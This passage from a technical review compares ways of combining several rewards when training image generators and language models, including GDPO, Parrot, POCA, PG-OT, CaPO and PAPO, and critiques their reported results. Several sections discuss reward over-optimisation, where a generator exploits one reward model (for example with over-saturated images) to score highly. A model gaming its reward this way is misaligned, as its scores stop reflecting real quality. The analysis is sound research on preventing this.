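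Lyu and colleagues did not test separate normalisation with ordinary sampling, so its effect without the tree is unknown. The PickScore gain does appear to hold when the tree's shape changes, since the later-branching variant scores 23.17, still well above the baseline's 22.59. Text accuracy fell by 0.035 in the same variant, so the 0.005 gap between Multi-GRPO and the baseline is too small to interpret.

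Dropping the factor $1/M$ from Multi-GRPO only triples every advantage, so the improvement on all three rewards must come from the larger updates. For text and colour, this improvement is larger than the difference between the baseline and standard Multi-GRPO. The baseline's advantages were not scaled up in the same way, so comparing it with the tripled version overstates the benefit of summing advantages. Larger updates are less likely to explain standard Multi-GRPO's PickScore gain, because under the textbook formula the baseline's advantages are, if anything, larger.

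### Tuned weights as the baseline

Equal weights are a weak baseline because a developer who saw PickScore stay almost flat would probably give it more weight. Lyu and colleagues therefore repeated the summed-reward training with a PickScore weight of 4, 7 or 10, leaving the other two weights at 1. This range is reasonable to search, since at a weight of 10, a drop of only 0.26 PickScore points lowers the summed reward as much as one wrong letter in ten.

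Each increase in the weight raised PickScore but lowered text accuracy and colour. Separate normalisation gave a higher PickScore than a weight of 4 and was competitive with the larger weights. Lyu and colleagues report that separate normalisation also had the best text accuracy and colour of all the versions, and conclude that no single change of weight reproduces its effect.

This experiment addresses the right question, but one of its results conflicts with the main table, where standard Multi-GRPO has lower text accuracy than the equal-weight baseline and so can't be the best of all versions. The claim that it is best could be true of the variant without $1/M$, which reached 0.955, but that variant had the advantage of larger updates. Lyu and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

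All three measures were also training rewards, so even though the test prompts were new, the scores can't show whether the model over-optimised those rewards. Lyu and colleagues also show example images, in which the baseline's lettering often looks flat and pasted on, while Multi-GRPO's fits the perspective and lighting of the scene. They chose these examples themselves and did not report a blind comparison by human raters.

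### Results from language models

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with summing rewards on language models, not image generators. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls, from −3 to 3, and another for correct formatting, either 0 or 1. Over five runs of each method, the median GDPO run finished with higher values of both rewards than the median run with summed rewards. They also tried summing rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. This matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to converge on formatting.

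In mathematics, the two rewards were for correct answers and short responses. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, GDPO improved accuracy over summed rewards by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With summed rewards, the correctness reward began to decline after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept rising. GDPO also did better on a coding task with three rewards.

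The five repetitions make the tool-calling result more dependable than a single run. But most of these rewards check whether an answer meets a fixed requirement. Image training usually also includes a preference model, so the noise that normalisation magnifies may matter more there.

### A direct comparison with an outside judge

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the GDPO rule on image generators with two rewards, PickScore and a checklist that measures how faithfully an image follows its prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, answers them for each image. The checklist reward is the share of "yes" answers. If an object is missing, the questions about its colour or position automatically count as "no".

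Ban and colleagues expected a plain sum of rewards to work poorly because the two rewards vary by different amounts within a group, which they argue makes the weights extremely hard to tune. For their main evaluations, they used Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better image in pairs made from 1,000 held-out prompts, judging each pair in both orders. GDPO won 51.3% of the comparisons against a sum of the same two rewards with fixed weights.

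With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of such a percentage is about 1.6 points if each prompt counts as one independent vote, so 51.3% is compatible with no difference. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that plain sums perform badly. Gemini 3 Flash did not score images during training, so the result is more informative about image quality than a rise in PickScore, although Gemini 3 Flash comes from the same family as the model that wrote the checklists.

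The checklist's design mattered more in the same study. When Ban and colleagues stopped linking each question to the ones it depends on, the resulting generator won 45.8% of comparisons against the full version. Replacing the prompt-specific questions with 15 general ones led to a 3.4-point drop.

They also compared their generator with one trained on a weighted sum of four preference models' scores, and human raters preferred theirs in 70.2% of pairs. This margin is much larger, but it can't be credited to GDPO because the two generators had different rewards as well as different rules for combining them.

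### An ablation in image editing

In *CrossTimeEdit*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train an editor for street panoramas. Given a recent view and instructions derived from satellite images, the editor recreates how the street looked about a decade earlier. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores each result from 0 to 10 on following the instructions (weight 0.45), preserving the background (0.30) and visual quality (0.25).

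Lu and colleagues adopted GDPO because the reward with the largest variance could dominate the update when they combined the three scores directly. All three scores come from the same model and use the same scale, but their spreads within a group could still differ.

Their ablation removed the separate normalisation. The table gives scores on 1,094 test locations, starting with the editor before reinforcement learning.

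| Version | Instructions | Background | Quality | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.919 | 6.698 | 6.543 | 6.759 |
| Without separate normalisation | 8.148 | 7.433 | 7.432 | 7.755 |
| With separate normalisation | 7.950 | 8.264 | 7.631 | 7.964 |

Without separate normalisation, the editor followed instructions slightly better but changed more of the background it should have left alone. This fits the reason for adopting GDPO if the instruction score varied most. The weighted total improved by 1.00 without separate normalisation and by 1.21 with it, so most of the gain did not depend on normalising separately.

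The weighted total is a demanding test for GDPO because it uses the same weights as the training reward. If the ablation kept those weights, the run that summed rewards was trained to maximize this total directly, yet it still scored lower than GDPO. Summing advantages may have made learning easier, or the difference may be due to chance, since Lu and colleagues report a single random seed for the reinforcement learning.

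The scores also moved a lot during training. On the validation set, the weighted total of the GDPO version fell from 7.901 at epoch 200 to 7.734 at epoch 220, a drop of 0.17, which is only a little smaller than the 0.21 gap in the ablation. Background preservation, where the ablation shows its largest effect, fell from 8.255 at epoch 200 to 7.739 at epoch 240. Lu and colleagues chose epoch 200 for their final model because it had the highest validation total.

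Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Lu and colleagues compared its judgements with those of 15 volunteers, who ranked whole models similarly. The volunteers did not see images from the ablation, so there is no human evidence that separate normalisation improved the edits.

### Adoption without a comparison

Some developers now normalise each reward separately for practical reasons. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), which trains generators that need only a few steps, mixes two kinds of prompt. Prompts that ask for lettering receive a text reward and PickScore, while the others receive only PickScore. The method normalises each reward before combining them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and gives PickScore the full weight when there is no text reward. Normalising first keeps the two kinds of prompt on a similar scale, which summing raw rewards would not do.

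*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also follows GDPO in normalising each reward separately, so that no reward dominates because of its scale. The rewards cover preference, faithfulness to the prompt and constraints. However, the formula takes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, whereas GDPO's first stage takes them from each prompt's group.

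The training library Flow-Factory offers both rules, which would make a controlled comparison easy, but Ping and colleagues did not run one. They used the library to reproduce the reward curves of three training algorithms on FLUX.1-dev, all with PickScore as the reward.

### When the order matters

Whether rewards are normalised before or after summing hardly matters when they have similar spreads within a group, as two pass-or-fail rewards usually do. In a group of 24 images, a pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the images earn it and 0.2 if only one does. Normalising two such rewards separately can therefore change their relative weight by a factor of at most 2.5, as long as both vary within the group.

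The order matters much more when a pass-or-fail or text-accuracy reward is combined with a preference score that has a narrow range, as in OCR-Color-10. A developer could remove most of that imbalance by measuring each reward's typical standard deviation within groups and dividing the raw reward by it once, before training. The rewards would then start with similar influence under either rule. Summing advantages would still adjust the weights during training, which could help when one reward is nearly solved and the original weights no longer suit the task.

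The weight sweep by Lyu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether this continual adjustment helps, but it measures only the rewards used in training. A fairer test would set the weights in the summed-reward version from the rewards' measured spreads, match the size of the advantages across the two versions, run both with several random seeds, and have people or a model not used in training judge the images. Ban and colleagues' result suggests that the remaining difference may be small once the raw weights are reasonable.

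## Can training favour images that no other image beats on every reward?

Summing rewards and summing advantages both give each image a single number, which within a group is a weighted sum of its scores. Other methods compare images reward by reward and favour those that no other image beats on every reward. This test, called Pareto dominance, comes from multi-objective optimisation.

### Dominance and what a weighted sum misses

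One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of images in a group that no other image in the group dominates. The invented group below has six images of a sign, scored for text accuracy and for human preference, with preference rescaled to between 0 and 1. The last column gives the advantage from summing the two rewards with equal weights.

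| Image | Text accuracy | Preference | Images that dominate it | Images it dominates | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | none | E | 1.17 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | D, F | −0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.00 | none | none | 1.17 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | B | F | −1.02 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.20 | A | none | 0.29 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.35 | B, D | none | −1.46 |

A, B and C form the front. The front depends only on the order of the images on each reward, so it stays the same if a developer multiplies PickScore by 100 or takes its logarithm.

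No weighted sum can rank B first. With a weight of $w$ on text and $1-w$ on preference, A scores $0.3+0.7w$, C scores $1-0.7w$ and B always scores 0.5. For every $w$, A or C scores at least 0.65. On a plot of the two rewards, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the front has a dent there. Such a front is non-convex, and no weighted sum ranks a point in the dent first. With equal weights, B gets a negative advantage, while E, which A dominates, gets a positive one. Summing advantages gives the same signs here, since it only changes the weights.

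Passing over B isn't always a fault, because a sum of expected rewards measures averages over many images. A generator that makes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.65 on both rewards, which is better than always making B. But B is better for a user who wants one sign that is both readable and decent-looking.

Training can also favour B without a Pareto method. The harmonic mean of two scores (two divided by the sum of their reciprocals) penalises imbalance, so B gets 0.50 while A and C get 0.46 each.

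### Parrot: learning only from the front

Parrot appears to be the first method to apply this test in reinforcement learning for image generators. Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, the CLIP score and how positive a feeling the image conveys. For each prompt, the method generates a batch of images, finds the ones on the front and sets the reward of all the others to zero. It then makes a policy-gradient update,

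$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n(\mathcal P)}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_k(x_0^i,c_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c_k),$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of images on the front and $n(\mathcal P)$ is its size. The prompt $c_k$ begins with a tag for reward $k$, and Parrot generates a separate batch for each tag. At generation time, users can include all the tags or only some of them to shift the balance between rewards, a kind of control that *ParetoSlider* (2026) aims to make continuous.

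This update selects images by dominance but weights them by their raw scores, so a reward with larger numbers still has more influence. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so if all the scores are positive, the update trains the generator to imitate every selected image and doesn't train it to avoid any.

When Parrot trained only the image generator, all four scores rose on a set of 1,632 prompts. The aesthetic score went from 0.576 to 0.707 and the preference score from 0.193 to 0.334. Parrot improved the average score by 22.6%, while DPOK, an earlier reinforcement-learning method trained on an equally weighted sum of the rewards, improved it by 0.6%. Because DPOK improved so little, the comparison is weak evidence against using weighted sums.

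Lee and colleagues also plotted training curves for two weighted sums, in which the sentiment score fell while aesthetics rose. (The preference score also fell according to the caption, but rose according to the main text.) In a study with 100 prompts, paid raters preferred the full system on all four qualities. That system also trains a language model to expand the user's prompt, so the raters' preference can't be attributed solely to favouring non-dominated images in training.

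### POCA: sorting from both ends

In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Parrot's selection rule inside GRPO. They trained AnyText, which generates images containing text, using text accuracy, the CLIP score and HPS-v2.1 as rewards. They found that the rewards conflicted on 50 of 100 training samples, and they blame such conflicts for unstable training.

POCA sorts each group of 16 images twice. The first sort finds the front, as in Parrot. The second reverses the sign of every score to find the images that dominate no other image. The first set is meant to supply good examples and the second bad ones. Images in neither set get an advantage of zero.

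Fan and colleagues say this removes ambiguous signals, but in the six-image group it does nearly the reverse. The upper set is A, B and C, and the lower set is C, E and F. Image C, which has the best preference score and the worst text, is in both. Only D drops out, and it gives no conflicting signal because it is below average on both rewards.

The published algorithm then computes a "multi-reward advantage" for each remaining image but includes no formula for it. The training settings follow DanceGRPO, where the advantage is a sum. If it is also a sum here, B would still get a negative advantage despite being in the upper set.

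The other half of POCA is a curriculum that moves from easier prompts to harder ones. Before each of three training stages, the current generator makes several images for every prompt, and their average text accuracy measures the prompt's difficulty. The method drops a few prompts at both extremes and sorts the rest into easy, medium and hard. The first stage uses 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard prompts, while the last uses 10% easy, 60% medium and 30% hard. Measuring the difficulty of all 20,000 prompts takes about 15 hours on eight GPUs.

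The table gives results on English prompts. Sentence accuracy is the share of texts that the generator rendered without error.

| Version | Sentence accuracy | CLIP score | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyText before this training | 0.7041 | 0.8827 | 0.2624 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.7246 | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
| Upper set only, as in Parrot | 0.7227 | 0.8990 | 0.2710 |
| Lower set only | 0.7274 | 0.9019 | 0.2712 |
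| Both sets | 0.7378 | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| Both sets with the curriculum | 0.7651 | 0.8985 | 0.2694 |
| Harmonic mean of the rewards | 0.7400 | 0.9029 | 0.2678 |

Parrot's one-way selection did no better on text than the plain sum. Sorting from both ends added 1.3 percentage points and the curriculum added another 2.7, but the final HPS score was slightly below the plain sum's. No run combined the curriculum with a weighted sum, so the 2.7-point gain may have little to do with Pareto sorting.

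The harmonic mean result fits the theory least well. Fan and colleagues adapted this formula from an earlier method called RPO, and it equals two-way sorting on sentence accuracy without discarding any images. In Chinese, too, it scored 0.6908, against 0.6867 for sorting. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of half a point either way could be chance. But if changing the formula works as well as sorting, the gain over the equally weighted sum may come from penalising imbalance between rewards rather than from dominance.

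In a study with 22 participants and 50 sets of images, people preferred POCA to AnyText and to the weighted sum on text accuracy, faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal. This is better evidence than the CLIP and HPS scores, which were also used as training rewards, but the study tested only the full method, including the curriculum.

### PG-OT: moving images towards a front

Parrot and POCA use the front as a filter, whereas *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a target for training. Its method, PG-OT, trains the generator by backpropagation through the reward models. Ba and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which makes an image in four steps. The four rewards were the CLIP score, HPS, and two models from earlier work led by Ba, ICT and HP.

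The offline version runs as follows:

1. Before training, generate 50 images for each prompt, score them and store the reward scores of those on the front.
2. During training, generate new images for the prompt and collect those that the stored front dominates.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the scores of these images to the scores on the front.
4. Change the generator's weights to reduce the cost of that match.

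Step 3 uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the least total cost. If $R(y_m)$ is the list of scores of new image $m$ and $R(x_j)$ that of front image $j$, the method chooses non-negative amounts $\gamma_{mj}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{m,j}\gamma_{mj}\,\lVert R(y_m)-R(x_j)\rVert^2 .$$

Every new image has to send out its full share, and every front image has to receive its full share. The new images therefore can't all move to the same convenient spot, and the training pulls them towards different parts of the front. (An extra entropy term makes the problem quick to solve and blurs the matching a little.)

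The paper is inconsistent about which images count as dominated. Its formula for step 2 requires every point on the front to dominate the image. In the six-image group, none of D, E and F would count as dominated, because C has worse text than all three. The algorithm in the appendix only mentions scores "dominated by the frontier", which could mean that being dominated by one point is enough.

Squared distance, unlike dominance, also depends on the units of each reward. For images of one prompt, Ba and colleagues report a typical standard deviation of 0.09 for ICT and 0.0006 for HP. If the code used the formula as written, an ordinary difference in ICT would count more than 20,000 times as much as an ordinary difference in HP. Yet PG-OT raised HP on 85% of prompts, so the code may well rescale the scores.

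The online version pools the images that parallel processes have just made for the same prompt, rather than using a stored front. Each image's targets are all the others in the pool that dominate it, so the targets can improve along with the generator. Because each image is a single starting point, only one transport plan is possible. If the dominating images have equal weight, the loss is the average squared distance to them, and it pulls the image's scores towards their mean.

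The paper puts what it calls a decision-making agent between the two versions. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares sample images with examples of how training on each reward model typically goes wrong. If it finds early signs of these problems, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the main run, it dropped HPS at step 200 for over-saturated colour and vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600 for a pixelated texture. Only ICT and HP were left when the online version took over at step 800. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

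Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP strong reward models because they predict human preferences with 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. One of the two datasets used to calculate these figures, Pick-High, comes from the same earlier work as ICT and HP, so the comparison may overstate their advantage.

### What PG-OT's gains consist of

The main results show how many images beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP, and how many do so on all four rewards. If training had no effect and the rewards were unrelated, about 25% of images would beat the original's on two rewards and 6% on all four.

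| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Weighted sum, ICT:HP:CLIP:HPS = 2:3:2:3 | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Weighted sum, 4:4:1:1 | 29.53% | 12.44% | 3.74% |
| Targets for each prompt, squared error, no transport | 28.25% | 10.78% | 6.68% |
| PG-OT, offline only | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| PG-OT, offline with the agent | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
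| PG-OT, full | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The abstract's 11% gain is the gap, in percentage points, between 47.98% and the score of the run trained on HP alone. The weighted sums are 18 points or more behind. But the comparison on ICT and HP favours PG-OT, because those were the two rewards it was still using at the end of training, while the weighted sums kept training on all four. There is no control run with a weighted sum of just ICT and HP, so part of the 18-point gap may come from dropping two reward models rather than from the front or the transport.

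The ablation on four rewards is consistent with this. Without the agent, the offline method made only 7.35% of images better on every reward, well below the weighted sums. Adding the agent doubled that share. The title of *Strong Reward Only*, which proposes a framework described the same way, also emphasises the choice of reward models.

The full method does more than prune. Adding the online stage to the offline method with the agent raised the two-reward figure from 38.54% to 47.98%. PG-OT also beat a weighted sum by seven points when Ba and colleagues replaced the underlying algorithm with ReFL. The transport's contribution to these results is hard to judge because one of two reported figures is probably a mistake. The ablation row for PG-OT without transport (not shown above) has the same four-reward figures as the squared-error run, 10.78% and 6.68%, but its two-reward figure is 18.15%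 instead of 28.25%.

PG-OT also did poorly on some rewards. It improved the CLIP score on only 44% of prompts, and its HPS win rate was 62%, compared with 80% to 86% for the weighted sums. On three measures not used in training (PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor), PG-OT had the highest average of all the runs, by small margins.

Ten people also compared the images in pairs. They preferred PG-OT in 79.57% of comparisons with the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum (the "near 80%" in the abstract), 76.34% with the untrained generator and 61.29% with training on HP alone. The paper describes 300 prompts, but each of its seven percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 93, and none to a whole number out of 300. If 93 is the real number of comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of four or five points. The preference for PG-OT over the weighted sum would still be clear, but its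 lead over training on a single good reward model would be much less certain.

### Does a single global target cause over-optimisation?

Ba and colleagues built PG-OT on a theory about why rewards go wrong. Prompts differ in how high a reward their images can honestly earn, and training towards one target for all of them is supposed to push some images past that limit. They write the usual loss as

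$$L(x) = C - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R^k(x),$$

with $C$ a global upper bound on the reward.

The first half of the theory has support, since the highest ICT scores clearly differ across 20 prompts with 50 images each. The second half doesn't follow from this loss. $C$ is a constant, so its gradient is zero, and the training takes exactly the same steps whether $C$ is 1, 100 or a different number for each prompt. Only the gradient of the weighted sum affects the images, and it pushes them towards higher rewards without end.

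The paper's appendix attempts a proof that assumes a set of perceptually admissible images for each prompt. It defines an image as hacked if it scores higher than every admissible image on at least one reward but has lower perceived quality than all of them. It then argues that if $C$ is larger than $S$, the highest weighted sum of any admissible image, training pushes the weighted sum above $S$ and the image ends up hacked.

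This argument has two gaps. First, an image can exceed $S$ without exceeding the bound on any single reward. If A, B and C were the admissible images in the earlier example, the best total would be 1.3 and the bound on each reward would be 1.0. An image scoring 0.8 on both rewards would total 1.6 and break neither bound. Second, the drop in quality is assumed, not derived. It does follow if "admissible" means above some level of quality, because every image outside the set is then bad by definition. But the result then applies to any training that pushes rewards higher than good images can reach, and it does not depend on $C$.

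A target does matter with a squared-error loss, $(C-\sum_k w_k R^k)^2$, because the push weakens as the weighted reward approaches $C$ and stops when it gets there. If the target were too high for a prompt, the push would continue. PG-OT's loss works in a similar way, since it stops pushing an image that has reached the front. That is a sensible reason to expect less over-optimisation, but it doesn't apply to the linear loss in the paper, which has no stopping point at any value of $C$.

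Fitting the target to the prompt brought no clear gain by itself in two of the paper's baselines. One sets a separate target for each reward and prompt and minimises the squared error, without transport. As the table shows, it did about as well as the weighted sums on two rewards and worse on four. The other combines the bounds for each prompt into a weighted average and reached 29.84% and 13.66%, close to the weighted sums.

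### Choosing preference pairs

Dominance can also decide which images a generator learns from when the training uses pairs of winners and losers, as DPO does. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, call their version CaPO. (It shares several authors with Parrot, though the two lead authors named Lee are different people.) CaPO first replaces each raw score with an estimated win rate. For $N$ images of the same prompt from the original generator, image $i$ gets

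$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A score one point above another image's counts as a 73% chance of winning. This puts all the rewards on one scale, provided that differences in the raw scores really behave like this. Preference models trained on pairwise choices are built to do so. The other two rewards in the paper, VQAScore for agreement with the prompt and VILA for aesthetics, weren't, and the paper adjusts them to fit.

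CaPO then removes duplicates, so that an image like C can't appear on both sides, and draws the winner from the upper front and the loser from the lower front. Unlike DPO's loss, CaPO's loss trains the generator to match the size of the gap between the two images' average win rates.

The experiments isolate the effect of how pairs are chosen quite well, because both versions used the same calibrated rewards and 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts. The alternative adds up the rewards and pairs the images with the highest and lowest totals. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat the original on each reward model's score. MPS is the preference model.

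| Base model and pair selection | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, highest and lowest sum | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| SDXL, upper and lower front | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, highest and lowest sum | 57.8% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, upper and lower front | 59.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |

Choosing pairs from the front did at least as well in every comparison, and the 12-point gain in aesthetics on Stable Diffusion 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found a similar gain in aesthetics on that model, from 55.0% to 68.7%, with ordinary DPO as the loss. This is the best evidence for dominance among these methods, although the scores again come from the reward models used in training. On GenEval, which CaPO did not train on, SDXL's score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 and Stable Diffusion 3's from 0.68 to 0.71. Those figures compare CaPO with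 the original generators, not with training on pairs chosen by the sum.

*BalancedDPO*, which Ba and colleagues call BalancedPO, picks the winner of each pair by a majority vote of several preference scorers. Voting ignores the units of the scores, as dominance does, but it also produces a winner when the scorers disagree, so fewer pairs are wasted. Majority votes can form a cycle. If three scorers rank three images as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Similar scorers can also outvote a different one. With HPS-v2.1, PickScore and the CLIP score as voters, three scorers related to CLIP would outvote any scorer that reads text in the images.

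### When almost every image is on the front

Dominance becomes a weak filter as developers add rewards, because each new reward gives an image another way to avoid defeat. The effect is easy to calculate for unrelated rewards without ties. Rank the images by one reward. The $i$-th image from the top is on the front only if none of the $i-1$ images above it beats it on all the remaining rewards. The expected number of images on the front, with $K$ rewards and $n$ images, is therefore

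$$M_K(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{K-1}(i)}{i},\qquad M_1(n)=1.$$

For a group of 16, the size POCA uses, this gives 3.4 images with two rewards, 6.5 with three, 9.5 with four and 15.2 with eight. With eight unrelated rewards, Parrot's rule would keep nearly the whole group, POCA's lower set would be just as large, and PG-OT's online version would have few dominating images to use as targets.

A smaller share of images falls on the front when batches are large. In batches of 256 with four rewards, Parrot found 20% to 30% of images on the front, and the share grew slightly during training. The formula predicts 17%, so Parrot's rewards probably conflicted somewhat. But generating 256 images for one prompt takes a lot of computation, and most GRPO set-ups for images use between 12 and 24. The front also stays small when the rewards largely agree, but that is when summing them causes the least trouble.

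The other drawback comes from ignoring the size of differences. An image that is slightly ahead on one reward and far behind on all the others is still on the front, even though its small lead may be noise in a preference model. Even a reward made of random numbers would protect some images from being dominated, and adding it could never remove any from the front.

The same rule also protects images that exploit a single reward model. The image with the highest HPS-v2.1 score in its group is always on the front, even if that score comes from an oily, over-saturated look and the text in the image is gibberish. Parrot would reinforce it, and CaPO could pick it as a winner unless it also lies on the lower front. Requiring a minimum score on every reward would exclude such images, but the developer would then have to choose a threshold for each reward, which is much the same work as choosing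 weights.

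## Can the sum be corrected for priorities, overlap or disagreement?

Correcting the sum is less drastic than replacing it with a method that sorts images by dominance. Researchers have proposed corrections for cases where one reward matters more than another, where two rewards measure nearly the same thing, and where reward models disagree about a sample. Almost all the experiments used language models, so for image generators one can often only calculate what the formulas would do.

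### Giving one reward priority

A developer training a generator to make signs may want correct spelling first and attractive pictures second. Giving the preference reward a small weight enforces that order only on average. The advantages for spelling and preference vary from image to image, so a misspelled sign that scores very well on preference can still get a positive total advantage. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage priority inversion. It occurs when the main and auxiliary advantages have opposite signs and $\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}| > |A_{\text{main}}|$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the auxiliary reward.

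An older remedy, gating, sets the auxiliary reward to zero unless the main reward reaches some threshold. This protects the main reward, but the generator then learns nothing about looks from the misspelled signs. Yuan and colleagues' method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), keeps that information. It normalises both rewards within the group and then fuses them:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{main}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}} & \text{if the signs do not conflict,}\\[4pt] A_{\text{main}}\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right] & \text{if they do.}\end{cases}$$

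The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so the bracket stays between 0 and 1. A conflicting auxiliary advantage can therefore shrink the main advantage almost to zero but can't reverse its sign. For weak conflicts, $\tanh(u)$ is close to $u$, so the rule gives nearly the same result as a plain sum.

PAPO then subtracts the group's mean from the fused values and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can change the sign of an individual advantage, but the samples keep their order, so every sample with a positive main advantage still ranks above every sample with a negative one.

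In this invented group, three of four signs have the right spelling, which is a pass-or-fail reward, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Sign | Spelling | Spelling advantage | Preference advantage | Plain sum | PAPO, fused | PAPO, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| B | right | 0.58 | −0.45 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | right | 0.58 | −1.34 | −0.76 | 0.01 | −0.25 |
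| D | wrong | −1.73 | 1.34 | −0.39 | −0.61 | −1.31 |

The plain sum ranks D, a misspelled sign, above C, which is spelled correctly. PAPO ranks C above D, but C's advantage is slightly negative after centring, so training still makes C a little less probable.

The guarantee is weaker for graded rewards because it covers only pairs of images on opposite sides of the group's mean. In the earlier four-image group with text scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the second image's text score equals the mean. Its main advantage is therefore zero, and PAPO keeps its full preference advantage. With $\alpha=1$, that image gets 0.45 before centring and the only image with fully correct text gets 0.37, so the image with half its text wrong still ranks first, as it did when the advantages were simply added.

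The rule also changes abruptly at the mean. It keeps all of an image's positive preference advantage when the text is just above average and removes almost all of it when the text is just below.

Yuan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using a pass-or-fail main reward. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, with a main reward for correct answers and an auxiliary reward for answers of at most 8,000 tokens. PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for GRPO with added rewards and 50.9% for GDPO. Before this training, the model scored 53.4%, so both GRPO and GDPO reduced its accuracy. PAPO also kept 87.6% of answers within the length limit, compared with 81.2% for GRPO and 77.6% for GDPO.

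The average somewhat overstates the gain, because it gives the same weight to large and small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. PAPO solved 21 of them and GRPO solved 14, and that difference of seven problems accounts for 3.9 of the 8.9 points between the two averages. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gain was 5.4 points. In another task, which rewarded correct answers first and few tool calls second, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.9% with the same number of calls.

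Yuan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, with safety as the main reward and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. Those models read images and write text, and they did not test a diffusion or flow model. The fusion rule needs only two advantages per sample, so it could replace the sum in DanceGRPO. It doesn't obviously extend to three or more rewards unless the developer first merges all the auxiliary ones.

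### When two rewards measure the same thing

Correlated rewards count their shared part more than once. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of correlations $\rho_{jk}$ between the normalised rewards, and $w$ the list of weights. Olaleye and colleagues measure a reward's pull on the summed advantage by their covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A, A^k) = (\Sigma w)_k = w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}.$$

Suppose that HPS-v2.1, PickScore and the CLIP score each have a correlation of 0.7 with the other two, that a text-reading reward is uncorrelated with all three, and that every reward has a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. Each CLIP-based score then has a covariance of $1+0.7+0.7=2.4$ with the sum, while the text-reading reward has a covariance of 1. The corresponding correlations with the sum are 0.84 and 0.35. Even with equal weights, the sum mostly reflects what the CLIP-based scores have in common.

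Summing the rewards gives extra weight to whatever two preference models agree on. Their agreement deserves that weight if they agree because an image really is better, but if they agree because both inherited a quirk from CLIP, the sum counts the quirk twice. The correlation matrix doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Olaleye and colleagues designed Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO) for developers who want to remove the double counting. It multiplies the list of normalised advantages $\hat A$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before applying the weights:

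$$A = w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\hat A.$$

This step, known as whitening, turns the rewards into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. In the example, it has the same effect as cutting the weight of each CLIP-based score to $1/\sqrt{2.4}$, or 0.65, and leaving the text reward at 1. The correlation with the final advantage becomes 0.77 for each CLIP-based score and 0.50 for the text reward.

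Unequal weights make whitening risky. For two rewards with weights $a \ge b > 0$ and correlation $\rho$, the weights after whitening are

$$v_{1,2} = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} \pm \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}},$$

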